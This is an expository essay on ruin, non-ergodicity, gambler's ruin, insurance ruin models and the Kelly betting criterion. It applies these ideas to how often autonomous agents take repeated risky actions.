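# Ruin, non-ergodicity and repeated risky actions by autonomous agents

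## What ruin, expected value and non-ergodicity mean

In probability theory, a gambler, firm or other risk-taker is ruined when it enters a state that ends all its further gains. Mathematicians first studied ruin in seventeenth-century dice games, and insurers and investors have since used the same mathematics to estimate how long a business that repeatedly takes risks is likely to last. That time is often shorter than the individual risks suggest. Someone who accepts only bets that are favourable on average can still be almost certain to lose everything. The reason is a difference between two ways of taking an average, which is easy to overlook because they often give the same number.

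### Averages across copies and averages over time

The expected value of a gamble is the average of all its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Dutch mathematician Huygens gave an early statement of this rule in a letter of July 1656, included in *Correspondence of Huygens Regarding Games of Chance*. If p chances lead to a prize b and q chances lead to a prize c, the player's position is worth (pb + qc)/(p + q). In his example, a player has two chances of getting a third of the pot and five chances of getting half of it, so the position is worth 19/42 of the pot, or about 45 percent. The word "expected" is slightly misleading, because the player will receive either a third or a half of the pot, never 45 percent.

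The 45 percent is an ensemble average. In *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, the physicist Ole Peters (2010) explains this kind of average using parallel universes, in which a great many copies of the player are in the same position at the same moment. The ensemble average is the average of what all the copies receive, and with infinitely many copies it equals the expected value. The time average is the total one player receives over successive rounds, divided by the number of rounds.

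For simple games, the average across many people and the average over time agree. If a fair coin pays one dollar on heads and nothing on tails, a large crowd of people who each toss it once will average about 50 cents each, and one person who tosses it for a year will also average about 50 cents a toss. A quantity with this property is ergodic. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, state the property in two parts: the expected value of the quantity stays the same over time, and the average along a single path converges to that value "with probability one" as the path grows longer. "With probability one", which mathematicians also write as "almost surely", allows for exceptions that are logically possible but have probability zero, such as a fair coin that comes up tails forever.

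Ergodicity is a property of a particular quantity, and one game can have both ergodic and non-ergodic quantities. In the one-dollar coin game, the gain per toss is ergodic, but the player's total winnings are not, because their expected value rises by 50 cents with every toss.

A quantity is non-ergodic if its time average differs from its ensemble average. The definition in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) also includes cases where the time average never converges, or converges to a value that depends on where the path began and what happened along it. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of dependence on the starting point. A delivery robot may work in a small town or a big city, each with a different risk of destruction, and an average over the two places may suit neither.

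### A hundred people once, or one person a hundred times

Suppose a hundred people each take a one-in-six risk of death once, and each survivor receives 1,000 dollars. About 17 will die and about 83 will be paid. The average payment, counting the dead as receiving zero, is about 833 dollars per person.

If one person takes the same risk a hundred times in a row, the probability of surviving is (5/6)^100, or about one in 83 million. The chance of survival falls below a half after four rounds and to about one in a hundred after twenty-five, although the risk in each round stays the same.

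The payments are also non-ergodic. The single player's expected total over a hundred rounds is just under 5,000 dollars, since on average the player collects five payments before dying. Multiplying the crowd's first-round average of 833 dollars by a hundred would give a mistaken forecast of 83,300 dollars. If rounds continue to be counted after the player's death, the player's average payment per round almost surely sinks towards zero, whereas the crowd's average in the first round was 833 dollars. Baumann and colleagues call Russian roulette, which has the same odds, a classical illustration of non-ergodicity. Nassim Taleb, who writes on risk, begins a related thought experiment in a casino. In the part quoted in The Currency's *To reach your investing potential do these four things*, a hundred people each gamble a set amount, and an observer works out the returns at the end of the day by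 counting the money they have left. That method works for a crowd but does not give the prospects of one gambler who keeps coming back.

Death in this example is an absorbing state, which cannot be left once entered. *Ergodicity Economics*, the London Mathematical Laboratory's website on the research programme that Peters leads, lists absorbing states among the ways the two averages can become unequal. Ruin means entering an absorbing state that ends all further gains for a particular agent or organization. It matters whose gains end, because in the crowd 17 people are ruined while the other 83 carry on.

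Whether a state is absorbing can depend on the facts of the case, and can be a matter of degree. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, describe a gambler who has lost his whole fortune and cannot return to the game, but note that he may still earn more money outside it. An extinct species cannot recover. A bankrupt trading account is somewhere in between, because its recovery depends on whether anyone will refill it.

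### Three routes to ruin

Repeated risk-taking leads to ruin in three ways.

1. A finite reserve runs out. The gambler stakes a fixed amount each time, wealth wanders up and down, and a long enough run of losses takes it to zero. In a fair game against an opponent with unlimited funds this happens almost surely. With an edge in the gambler's favour the chance of ruin is below one, and the gambler's ruin formula gives its size.
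2. Wealth compounds at a negative growth rate. Here each result multiplies wealth instead of adding to it. The growth rate is the average change per round in the logarithm of wealth along one path, and it can be negative even where the expected value rises, as in a coin game that adds 50 percent on heads and takes 40 percent on tails.
3. A fatal event has a constant small chance at each action. The probability that a given action causes ruin, given that none has occurred before, is its hazard, and in the one-in-six example the hazard is about 17 percent every time.

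Someone who repeatedly loses 40 percent of their wealth never reaches exactly zero. In practice they are still ruined, because their wealth almost surely falls below any given positive level, and at some point they can't make the minimum bet, stay within a lender's limit or pay a bill.

Taleb and colleagues argue that anyone who takes a tiny risk of ruin as a "one-off", survives, and then takes another will go bust with probability one. That is correct if the hazard stays constant and the exposures never stop. They also recommend treating any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable, a much stronger claim that does not follow from the arithmetic alone. The hazard they use, one in ten thousand, gives about a one percent chance of ruin over a hundred exposures, so the risk depends heavily on how many exposures there will be.

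### When looking further ahead is enough

It is tempting to blame all three routes on expected value. But the phrase covers two different calculations, and they fail in different places.

One of them looks only one step ahead. Suppose the player of the one-in-six game could instead take a safe 100 dollars each round. A one-step calculation compares an expected 833 dollars with 100 and favors the deadly option every time. A calculation over all hundred rounds compares an expected total of a little under 5,000 dollars with 10,000 and favors the safe option. The second calculation still uses expected value, but it accounts for the later payments that a player loses by dying.

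Even with this correction, maximizing expected money can favor the deadly risk. A player who can switch between the two options and maximizes expected money over exactly 100 rounds does best by taking the safe payment in the first 88 rounds and the deadly risk in each of the last twelve, with about a one-in-nine chance of surviving them all. By then, the future income the player could lose is too small to justify choosing the safe payment. The correction counts death only as lost income, so anyone who thinks death is worse than that has to account for the additional harm separately.

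Maximizing expected value over the whole horizon can still lead to ruin. The standard example is from Kelly (1956), *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. A gambler with inside information bets at even money and wins each bet with probability q, which is more than a half. If he stakes everything he has each time, his expected capital after N bets is (2q)^N times his starting capital, and no other way of betting gives a higher expectation. If q is 0.9, his expected capital after a hundred bets is about 3 × 10^25 times his starting capital, but the chance that he has any money left is about one in 38,000. Kelly calls such an expectation "little comfort", since a gambler who bets this way indefinitely will go broke with probability one.

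Looking further ahead cannot help this gambler, because the expected value, (2q)^N, already includes every path on which he goes broke. It is enormous because the one path on which he never loses ends with 2^100 times his starting capital, which outweighs all the other paths combined.

Kelly's gambler and the player of the one-in-six game both face a constant chance of losing everything each round, but only the gambler's gains grow from round to round. The player's payment stays at 1,000 dollars while the chance of being alive to collect it shrinks by a sixth each round, so the ensemble average shrinks toward zero, and the time average also ends at zero. These payments therefore meet Baumann and colleagues' looser standard of asymptotic ergodicity, which requires only that the two averages agree in the long run. The gambler's capital doubles with each win while his chance of survival falls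 by a tenth each bet, so the ensemble average rises by 80 percent a bet for as long as he plays, and the two averages permanently diverge.

Running out of a finite reserve at fixed stakes comes from calculating only one step ahead. The average gain per bet leaves out the good bets a gambler can no longer make after running out of money. Accepting a small, repeated chance of a fatal event is the same mistake, provided that the gains do not compound. When gains compound, even maximizing expected value over the whole horizon leads to ruin almost surely as the horizon lengthens. The same is true of a repeated fatal risk if the amount at risk grows faster than the chance of survival shrinks.

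Kelly gives an example in which a gambler should maximize his expected gain on every bet. The gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest his winnings. If he maximizes his expected gain each week, then with probability one he will get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently. The odds and the information are the same as when he can reinvest, but his winnings no longer compound. Peters and Gell-Mann criticize a textbook by Chernoff and Moses for missing this difference. The textbook advises repeating a game with a favourable expected value many times, because the player's money is "bound to increase". That is good advice for the one-dollar bettor, but it can be ruinous for someone whose stakes grow and shrink with their wealth.

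Kelly also concedes a point that later critics would press, that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler weighs being broke against having a fortune. A person who valued each extra dollar equally, at any level of wealth, would have no reason to regret staking everything. The mathematics therefore shows that maximizing expected wealth leads to ruin in this game, but it does not settle whether doing so is a mistake.

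### Where the ideas come from

Expected value began as a way to divide the pot when players abandon a game halfway. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat discussed this problem in letters in 1654 and agreed that each player should take the expected value of his winnings. As Peters remarks, the question was about fairness and did not involve repeated play. In 1657 Huygens published a short book in Latin on games of chance, which ended with five problems for readers. The last of these later became known as Gambler's Ruin. A history page at Leiden University traces it to the correspondence of Pascal and Fermat, which had reached Huygens through Pierre de Carcavi in Paris. In the problem, two players start with twelve points each, points pass from loser to winner, and whoever reaches zero is out.

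Daniel Bernoulli raised the first serious doubt about the expected value rule in 1738. In his memoir, translated into English as Bernoulli (1954), *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, he begins with the accepted definition of expected value, then argues that people of different means cannot all judge a gamble by the same rule. He proposed averaging the usefulness of money instead of its amount, and suggested logarithmic utility, a scale on which each doubling of wealth adds the same utility and zero wealth is infinitely bad.

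The question about time came from physics. The pressure of a gas is an average over time of countless molecular impacts. Nobody could calculate this average directly, so Ludwig Boltzmann in 1871 and James Clerk Maxwell in 1879 substituted an average over an imagined ensemble of states. The ergodic hypothesis is the assumption that this substitution is valid. It is reasonable for a gas in equilibrium, because the pressure stays steady. Peters objects to applying it to a person's wealth, which mostly grows or shrinks.

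Kelly used the logarithm of wealth in 1956 because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. He did not rely on physics or on any theory of what money is worth to people. Peters connected these ideas in a 2011 paper. He argued that an ensemble average matters to a decision-maker only when many participants pool their results or when the average happens to match what one participant experiences over time. Economists have disputed how much of their subject this overturns.

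Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by rewarding its actions, normally with the goal of maximizing the expected sum of rewards. Baumann and colleagues point out that this is an average over infinitely many runs, whereas the owner of a deployed agent may care about how that one agent does over a long life. The difference matters sooner for agents that act quickly. If each action carries a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin, the chance of having been ruined after ten thousand actions is 63 percent. A person who takes that risk once a day needs about 27 years to take it ten thousand times, while an agent that takes it every ten seconds needs 28 hours.

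## Running out of a finite reserve

A gambler bets one dollar at a time at even money. Each bet wins with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p, and play stops when the gambler reaches either zero or a target of N dollars. Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, works out the chance of reaching the target by looking only at the first bet. Let P(i) be that chance for a gambler who has i dollars. A win puts the gambler in the position of someone who started with i + 1 dollars, and a loss in the position of someone who started with i − 1, so

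P(i) = p P(i + 1) + q P(i − 1).

Since p + q = 1, the left side equals p P(i) + q P(i), and rearranging gives

P(i + 1) − P(i) = (q/p) (P(i) − P(i − 1)).

Each extra dollar of reserve therefore adds q/p times as much to the chance of success as the dollar before it. Adding up these steps, and using the fact that P(N) is 1, gives

P(i) = (1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N).

In a fair game every dollar adds the same amount, and the chance is simply i/N.

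The formula solves Huygens's twelve-point problem. One player scores by throwing 11 with three dice and the other by throwing 14. There are 27 ways to throw 11 and 15 ways to throw 14, so the odds on each scoring throw are 9 to 5 in the first player's favor. The first player's odds of winning the whole match are (9/5)^12 to 1, or about 1,157 to 1.

Against an opponent with unlimited funds, play has no target at which it stops, so N grows without limit. If p is above one half, (q/p)^N shrinks to zero and the chance of ever going broke is (q/p)^i. If p is one half or less, the gambler goes broke with probability 1.

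Lancaster University's *Repeated trials and simple random walks* explains why the reserve appears as an exponent. To go broke, a gambler with k pounds must lose a single pound k times. If R is the chance of eventually losing one pound, the chance of losing all k is R^k. If the gambler wins each bet with probability p and loses it with probability q, considering the first bet gives R = q + pR², which has the solutions 1 and q/p.

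Ruin in a fair game can take a very long time. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* gives the average length of a fair game with one-dollar bets as x(a − x), where x is the starting money and a is the target. Someone who starts with one dollar and wants 100 plays 99 bets on average, although half of these gamblers lose their dollar on the first bet. The average length grows without limit as the target rises, so the average time to ruin against an opponent with unlimited money is infinite, even though ruin is certain.

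### The stake matters more than the edge

Suppose p is 0.51, so that the gambler gains two cents on average for every dollar staked. If the gambler starts with 100 dollars and stakes 10 dollars on each bet, the chance of ever going broke is (0.49/0.51)^10, or about 67 percent. If each stake is 1 dollar, the chance is 1.8 percent. The edge is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the size of the stake relative to the reserve.

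| Fixed stake | Average gain per bet | Chance of ever going broke |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.02 | 1.8% |
| $2 | $0.04 | 13.5% |
| $10 | $0.20 | 67% |
| $50 | $1.00 | 92% |
| $100 | $2.00 | 96% |

Someone who considered only the next bet would choose the last row. A gambler with a larger edge needs a smaller reserve, but still needs one. Keeping the chance of ruin below 1 percent requires a reserve of 116 bets when p is 0.51, and 23 when p is 0.55.

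The chance of ruin stays below one even when the betting never ends, because the danger shrinks as the reserve grows. Gamblers who start with ten bets in reserve at p = 0.51 and go broke do so after 500 bets on average. Those who survive much longer have usually built up a reserve that an ordinary losing run can't exhaust. When a fatal event has a constant hazard, the danger stays the same however long the agent survives.

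This protection depends on the stake staying fixed while the reserve grows. A gambler who raises the stake after wins but never lowers it after losses may never have more than, say, twenty bets in reserve. A run of twenty losses will then almost surely occur eventually, even if every bet is favourable. Staking a constant share of wealth is different because the stake also shrinks after losses.

### Why a gambler with bad odds should bet big

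When the odds are unfavourable, small stakes are the wrong choice for someone who must reach a target. Suppose a gambler has 100 dollars, needs 200, and can only play American roulette, where a bet on red wins with probability 18/38. Staking everything on one spin succeeds 47 percent of the time, while betting one dollar at a time succeeds about once in 37,650 attempts. *gamblers ruin prob win* (Meyer, 2013) shows that the chance of getting 100 dollars ahead this way stays below 1 in 37,648 however much money the gambler starts with.

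Siegrist's equations for the gambler's average fortune explain the difference. The gambler finishes with either the target or nothing, so the expected final sum is the target multiplied by the chance of success. It also equals the starting money minus the casino's average take, which is about 5.3 cents for every dollar staked. Putting the two together gives

chance of success = (starting money − 0.053 × expected total staked) / target.

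One bold bet stakes 100 dollars and loses 5.26 dollars on average. The one-dollar bettor stakes about 1,900 dollars before the game ends and loses, on average, almost the entire 100 dollars. The best plan is therefore to expose as little money as possible to the unfavourable odds.

Bold play means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in their 1965 book on gambling that no other strategy gives a better chance of reaching the target in an unfavourable game at even money. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2018) describes that result and its limits. In a favourable game, by contrast, the smallest stake is best, because every dollar staked adds to the expected final sum. At p = 0.51, a gambler who wants to turn 100 dollars into 200 succeeds 98 percent of the time with one-dollar bets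 and 51 percent of the time with a single 100-dollar bet.

A limit on stakes can also make bold play suboptimal. Suppose a gambler has 49 dollars, needs 100, and may bet at most 30 at a time. Betting 30 and losing leaves 19 dollars, which three wins in a row can raise only to 98. Betting 29 and losing leaves 20, which three wins can raise to exactly 100. When wins are rare enough, the smaller first bet is better. Schweinsberg proves that for some stake limits, bold play is suboptimal at all unfavourable odds.

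All these results assume that missing the target by a dollar is as bad as losing everything. That may be true of a debtor who must pay 200 dollars by morning, but someone who would be content to keep the 100 dollars should not play.

### The insurer's version

Sigman also applies the gambler's formula to a small insurer that earns one dollar a day and, on some days, pays a two-dollar claim. Its reserve goes up or down by one dollar each day, exactly like the gambler's. Real claims vary in size and can arrive at any time. The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg introduced a model with both features in 1903, and Harald Cramér later developed it. In the Cramér-Lundberg model, the reserve at time t is

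u + ct − (sum of all claims up to time t),

where u is the starting reserve and c is the premium income per unit of time. Claims arrive at random at an average rate λ, and their sizes are independent with mean μ. Premiums must exceed average claims, so c must be greater than λμ, or ruin is certain. The safety loading is the excess as a share of average claims. A 20 percent loading means that c = 1.2λμ.

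Lundberg found a simple bound on the chance of ruin. It uses a number R, the adjustment coefficient, which is the positive solution of

λ(E[e^(RX)] − 1) = cR,

where X is the size of a claim and E stands for expected value. With this choice of R, the quantity e^(−R × reserve) has a constant expected value over time. It starts at e^(−Ru), and if the reserve falls below zero it rises above one. A positive quantity whose average stays at e^(−Ru) can't exceed one with a probability greater than e^(−Ru), so the chance of ruin is at most e^(−Ru). The gambler's formula has the same form, with q/p in place of e^(−R).

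Suppose claim sizes follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that a claim exceeds x times the average is e^(−x). If money is measured in average claims and time in average intervals between claims, so that c = 1.2, the formula in *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model* (Klinge and Schmeck, 2026) gives a ruin probability of (1/1.2)e^(−u/6), where u is the starting reserve. This probability is 83 percent with no starting reserve and 0.020 percent with a reserve of 50 average claims, slightly below Lundberg's bound of 0.024 percent.

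An insurer can also use the bound to set its premium, as *On multivariate modifications of Cramer Lundberg risk model with constant intensities* (2018) explains. The insurer chooses the ruin probability it will accept, finds the R that gives this bound, and then finds the premium that gives this R. For exponential claims and a reserve of 50, accepting a 1 percent chance of ruin requires a loading of about 10 percent.

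### When one claim is enough

The bound holds only if very large claims are extremely rare. In a Pareto distribution, the chance of a large claim falls as a power of its size, much more slowly than exponentially. For example, in one version with tail exponent 2 and an average claim of one, the chance of a claim larger than x is 1/(1 + x)². About one claim in 2,600 is then more than 50 times the average, compared with about one in 5 × 10^21 for exponentially distributed claims.

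For Pareto claims, the expected value of e^(RX) is infinite for every positive R, so there is no adjustment coefficient and no exponential bound. Klüppelberg (2004), in *Ruin Probabilities and Overshoots for General Levy Insurance Risk Processes*, notes that the same holds for all subexponential distributions, a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. For these distributions, when the reserve u is large, a formula in *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) gives the chance of ruin as approximately λ/(c − λμ) times the area under the claim tail beyond u. With a 20 percent loading and a reserve of 50, this is 5 × 1/51, or 9.8 percent, roughly 500 times the figure for exponential claims.

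The formula becomes exact only as the reserve grows without limit, and its 9.8 percent is too low for a reserve of 50. Solving the model numerically gives about 14 percent. The result also depends on more than the tail exponent. Another common version of the Pareto distribution has the same exponent and average but a minimum claim of one half. Claims above 50 are about a quarter as frequent in that version, and the formula gives 2.5 percent.

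Exponential and Pareto claims also ruin an insurer in different ways. With exponential claims, ruin typically comes after a long stretch in which claims arrive about 20 percent more often than usual and are about 20 percent larger. The insurer then pays out 1.44 per unit of time and takes in 1.2, so a reserve of 50 lasts for about 250 claims, which gives the insurer time to notice and raise premiums.

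With Pareto claims there is usually no such warning. *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021) uses the "principle of a single big jump", where one very large claim accounts for essentially all of an extreme loss. *A new class of large claim size distributions* (2013) gives the mathematical basis for this principle. For subexponential claims, the total has nearly the same chance of exceeding a very high level as the largest claim alone.

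This principle also explains the formula. The reserve typically grows by 0.2 per unit of time, so at time t it is about 50 + 0.2t. If we add up, over all future times, the chance that a single claim exceeds the reserve at that time, we get 5/51. The true probability is higher because smaller claims have sometimes already reduced the reserve when the large one arrives.

A bigger reserve therefore helps much less with Pareto claims than with exponential ones. Doubling the reserve from 50 to 100 average claims cuts the chance of ruin from exponential claims to about one in 21 million, but only halves the formula's figure for Pareto claims. Reducing the Pareto figure to 0.02 percent would take a reserve of about 25,000 average claims. Limiting what the insurer pays on any one claim is more effective, because the chance of ruin then always has an upper bound that falls exponentially as the reserve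 grows.

Moderate claims can have the same effect if they arrive together, as when hail damages many vehicles at once. Klinge and Schmeck group claims into random clusters while keeping the average total loss unchanged, and prove that such clustering always lowers the adjustment coefficient when one exists. If the largest clusters are heavy-tailed, the chance of ruin falls only as a power of the reserve, even though each claim is small.

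### What an agent can run out of

The formulas apply most directly to an agent that spends or trades on someone's behalf, because it has a reserve of money. However, they require a known edge, and a small edge is hard to measure. Telling a win rate of 51 percent from one of 50 percent with reasonable confidence takes about 10,000 bets, and a gambler with ten bets in reserve would probably go broke long before then. An owner can also refill an empty account, so a looser definition of ruin may fit better. In some insurance models, a company is ruined only if its reserve stays negative for long enough.

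An error allowance is another kind of reserve. A service that promises to be available 99.9 percent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Unlike an insurer, the service can't replenish its reserve by performing well, so the allowance only shrinks until the next month begins. The risk of running out depends on how many errors to expect before the reset. If an agent may make 100 errors a month and each action has a 1 percent chance of error, taking 8,000 actions a month will exceed the allowance in roughly one month out of a hundred, while taking 10,000 will exceed it in almost half of all months.

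Backups act like a reserve only if each one is lost to a separate event. If a database has three copies, the data can survive two independent disk failures, but an agent whose password lets it delete all three copies can destroy them all at once.

Customer trust fits the model least well. It has no natural unit, and nobody can directly measure how much is left. Many small mistakes may deplete it slowly, as exponentially distributed claims deplete an insurer's reserve, but a single serious breach can also destroy it at once. An agent's long record of small, forgiven mistakes is therefore little evidence of how customers would respond to a large one.

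## Compounding bets and the Kelly rule for stake size

A gambler who stakes a fixed amount becomes safer as their reserve grows. That protection disappears when each result multiplies wealth, because the amount at risk then grows with wealth. A fair-coin game that adds 50 percent to a player's wealth on heads and takes 40 percent on tails shows how dangerous this can be.

A player who starts with 100 dollars has 150 dollars after heads or 60 after tails, an average of 105. Expected wealth grows by 5 percent a round and reaches about 13,150 dollars after 100 rounds. But one heads and one tails, in either order, turn 100 dollars into 100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 90 dollars. Heads and tails come up about equally often in a long game, so the typical player loses 10 percent every two rounds. This is a loss of about 5 percent a round, since the typical factor per round is the square root of 1.5 × 0.6, or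 about 0.949.

The proof applies the law of large numbers to the logarithm of wealth, as Kelly did. If X₁, X₂ and so on are the factors in each round, each either 1.5 or 0.6, then wealth after n rounds satisfies

log(Wₙ/W₀) = log X₁ + log X₂ + … + log Xₙ.

Dividing by n gives an average of n independent terms, which almost surely converges to

½ log 1.5 + ½ log 0.6 = ½ log 0.9 ≈ −0.053.

This is the growth rate, in natural logarithms. Almost surely, the average stays below −0.05 after some round. From then on, wealth after n rounds is less than W₀e^(−0.05n), which shrinks to zero.

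A player is ahead only if more than 55.7 percent of rounds come up heads. After 100 rounds, this requires at least 56 heads, which 13.6 percent of players get. After 1,000 rounds, it requires at least 558, which about one player in 7,000 gets. The median player has 52 cents left of 100 dollars after 100 rounds.

*Optimal Betting* (2025) uses the central limit theorem alongside the law of large numbers to describe how widely results spread around the typical one. In the coin game, the logarithm of wealth typically falls by 5.3 over 100 rounds, with a standard deviation of 4.6, so some players are still ahead. Over 1,000 rounds it typically falls by 53, while the standard deviation rises only to 14.5. The share of winners shrinks towards zero because the fall is proportional to the number of rounds, while the spread is proportional only to the square root of that number.

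More than half of the expected 13,150 dollars comes from players who get at least 71 heads in 100 rounds, and only about one player in 62,000 does. A group of a thousand would probably include no such player, so its average would probably be far below the expected value.

### Staking everything on a good bet

Kelly's gambler stakes all his money on every bet, at even money. If he wins each bet 60 percent of the time, his expected wealth after 20 rounds is 1.2²⁰, or about 38 times his starting amount. His chance of having any money left is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000, and in that case he has more than a million times his starting amount.

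As the number of rounds grows, expected wealth goes to infinity, but wealth almost surely goes to zero, so the expected value of its limit is zero. The one path without a loss counts towards the expected value after any finite number of rounds, but has probability zero in the limit.

A standard theorem, called dominated convergence, allows the limit and the expectation to change places if a single random quantity with a finite expected value is at least as large as wealth in every round. The smallest possible candidate here is the highest wealth the gambler ever reaches. A gambler who wins k times before the first loss reaches 2ᵏ times the starting amount, so the expected value of that peak is

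0.4 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + 1.2³ + …),

which is infinite. The theorem therefore does not apply.

The expected payout grows without limit only if the bank can pay sums that double forever, so a limit on payouts removes the discrepancy. If the bank can pay at most a million times the starting amount, the expected payout peaks at about 37 times the starting amount after 20 rounds and falls by 40 percent with each further round.

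### The stake that makes wealth grow fastest

*The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) introduces Kelly's 1956 rule by pointing out that staking everything leads to ruin and staking almost nothing earns almost nothing. Edward Thorp, the mathematician who developed the theory of card counting in blackjack, learned of Kelly's paper in 1960 and used the rule in casinos.

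Suppose a gambler always stakes the same fraction f of current wealth at even money. Each win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If the gambler wins with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p, the law of large numbers gives a growth rate of

G(f) = p log(1 + f) + q log(1 − f).

To find the best fraction, differentiate:

G′(f) = p/(1 + f) − q/(1 − f) = (p − q − f) / ((1 + f)(1 − f)).

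The slope of the growth rate is zero when f = p − q, positive below that point and negative above it, so growth is highest at this stake, called the Kelly fraction. For a bet won 60 percent of the time, the Kelly fraction is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20 percent of wealth. Wealth then grows by 2.03 percent a round along a typical path, a rate also given in *The Kelly Criterion*, a Stanford web page. Expected wealth grows by 4 percent a round, so the two averages differ even at the best stake.

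Above 20 percent, larger stakes reduce growth, and near 39 percent growth falls to zero. According to Thorp, wealth almost surely grows without limit below this critical fraction and almost surely shrinks towards zero above it, even though every bet is favourable. At exactly the critical fraction, wealth swings forever between arbitrarily high and low levels.

The results after 20 rounds of the 60 percent bet, in multiples of starting wealth, are:

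| Share of wealth staked | Expected wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.49 | 1.35 | 76% |
| 20% (Kelly) | 2.19 | 1.50 | 60% |
| 40% | 4.66 | 0.95 | 42% |
| 60% | 9.65 | 0.18 | 25% |
| 100% | 38.3 | 0 | 0.004% |

Expected wealth rises all the way down the table, but median wealth peaks at the Kelly fraction. The gambler is more likely to finish ahead by staking 10 percent, which requires 11 wins out of 20, than by staking 20 percent, which requires 12. Someone who only wants to finish ahead would therefore bet less than the Kelly fraction.

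Thorp also gives a formula for unequal gains and losses. If each dollar staked gains b dollars with probability p and loses a dollars with probability q, the best fraction of wealth to stake is (bp − aq)/(ab). In the coin game that opened this section, b is 0.5 and a is 0.4, so the best fraction is 0.05/0.2, or 25 percent. A player who stakes a quarter of their wealth multiplies their wealth by 1.125 on heads and 0.9 on tails, so the typical path grows by about 0.6 percent a round. Staking half gives factors of 1.25 and 0.8, which cancel, so the typical path does not grow.

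The coin game is therefore ruinous only because its rules commit the player's whole wealth. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) proves that some stake gives positive growth if at least one available bet has a positive expected gain, and that the best stake is zero if none does. A gambler who can choose the stake freely can therefore use the expected gain to decide whether to bet, and needs the expected logarithm of wealth only to decide how much.

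### What Breiman proved

Kelly compared gamblers who always stake a fixed fraction of their money. A gambler might do better by varying the stake with past results or with the distance to a goal. The statistician Breiman compared Kelly's strategy with all such strategies in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961).

He showed that no strategy can stay far ahead of Kelly's in the long run. If a rival's stakes remain essentially different from Kelly's, the rival's wealth divided by the Kelly gambler's almost surely approaches zero. The proof uses the fact that this ratio never rises on average from one round to the next. *Optimal strategies for repeated games* extends the result to a much broader class of bets and shows that the expected ratio is at most one after any number of rounds.

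Breiman's long-run result distinguishes the Kelly strategy from staking everything each round, but the expected wealth ratio does not. After one round of the 60 percent bet, a gambler who stakes everything has either 2/1.2 ≈ 1.67 times as much as the Kelly gambler or nothing. The expected ratio is 0.6 × 2/1.2 = 1, and it is still 1 after 20 rounds, when the gambler who stakes everything is almost certainly broke.

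Breiman also studied how long it takes to reach a distant wealth goal. As the goal rises, the expected time under Kelly's strategy approaches the shortest possible, and it never exceeds that of another strategy by more than a fixed number of rounds, however high the goal is. By Thorp's approximation, multiplying wealth by a thousand with the 60 percent bet takes about 340 rounds on average at a 20 percent stake, and more than 450 at a stake of either 10 or 30 percent.

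Kelly's strategy is usually not the best way to reach a fixed target in a fixed number of rounds. In Thorp's extreme example, a gambler must turn 1 dollar into 1,024 dollars in ten rounds. Only staking everything each round can succeed, so Kelly's strategy has no chance. Yet Breiman proved that for coin bets, the gap between Kelly's chance of success and the best possible chance shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. The two results are compatible because the best possible chance in Thorp's example is already small, at 0.6 percent for a 60 percent win rate.

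Breiman could not find the fastest strategy for reaching a nearby goal, but he conjectured that a gambler should use Kelly stakes until wealth passes some threshold and then bet just enough to reach the goal with one win. *How Not to Win a Million Dollars* (2011) disproves this with a favourable game in which another strategy's expected time to reach the goal is at most 13/14 that of any such threshold strategy.

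None of these theorems specifies how long the long run is. Thorp considers a bet won 51 percent of the time, for which the Kelly fraction is 2 percent. After 10,000 bets, a gambler who stakes 2 percent has only about a 69 percent chance of being ahead of one who stakes 1 or 3 percent on the same bets. Raising that chance to 98 percent takes about 160,000 bets. After a single bet, a gambler who staked more than 2 percent is ahead of one who staked 2 percent 51 percent of the time.

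### Why gamblers bet less than the formula

A Kelly gambler's wealth is volatile. For small edges, Thorp's approximation gives a probability of x that wealth will at some point fall to a fraction x of its starting level. Even with a correctly measured edge, the gambler has a 50 percent chance of at some point falling to half the starting amount and a 10 percent chance of falling to a tenth.

Fractional Kelly means staking a fixed share of the Kelly amount, most often half. The growth rate is nearly flat for stakes close to the Kelly amount, so halving the stake reduces growth by only about a quarter. It also cuts the chance of ever losing half the starting wealth from one in two to one in eight. Thorp reports that most gamblers and investors he knows prefer this tradeoff.

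The estimated edge may be wrong, which is another reason to bet less. At even money the Kelly fraction equals the estimated edge, so a gambler who thinks a 60 percent bet wins 70 percent of the time will stake 40 percent of their wealth. That is just above the critical fraction, so their wealth almost surely shrinks towards zero over repeated bets. A gambler who instead estimates 50 percent stakes nothing and only misses out on growth.

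Such errors are common when the estimate rests on little data. If a gambler tosses the 60 percent coin 20 times and uses the share of heads as the probability of heads, there is a 25 percent chance of seeing at least 14 heads and therefore staking 40 percent or more. With half Kelly, the stake would reach the critical fraction only if the estimate approached 90 percent.

Thorp, an experienced user of the Kelly rule, thinks that estimated edges in the stock market are more likely to be too high than too low. A trading system may look successful only because someone found it by searching old data, and a system that really works attracts competitors who reduce its profits. In 1994 he tested a sports betting system for 101 days with $50,000 and made a profit of $123,000. The model had predicted about $89,000, using estimates that he and his partner had deliberately kept low. One test of this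 length cannot show how much of the profit came from skill.

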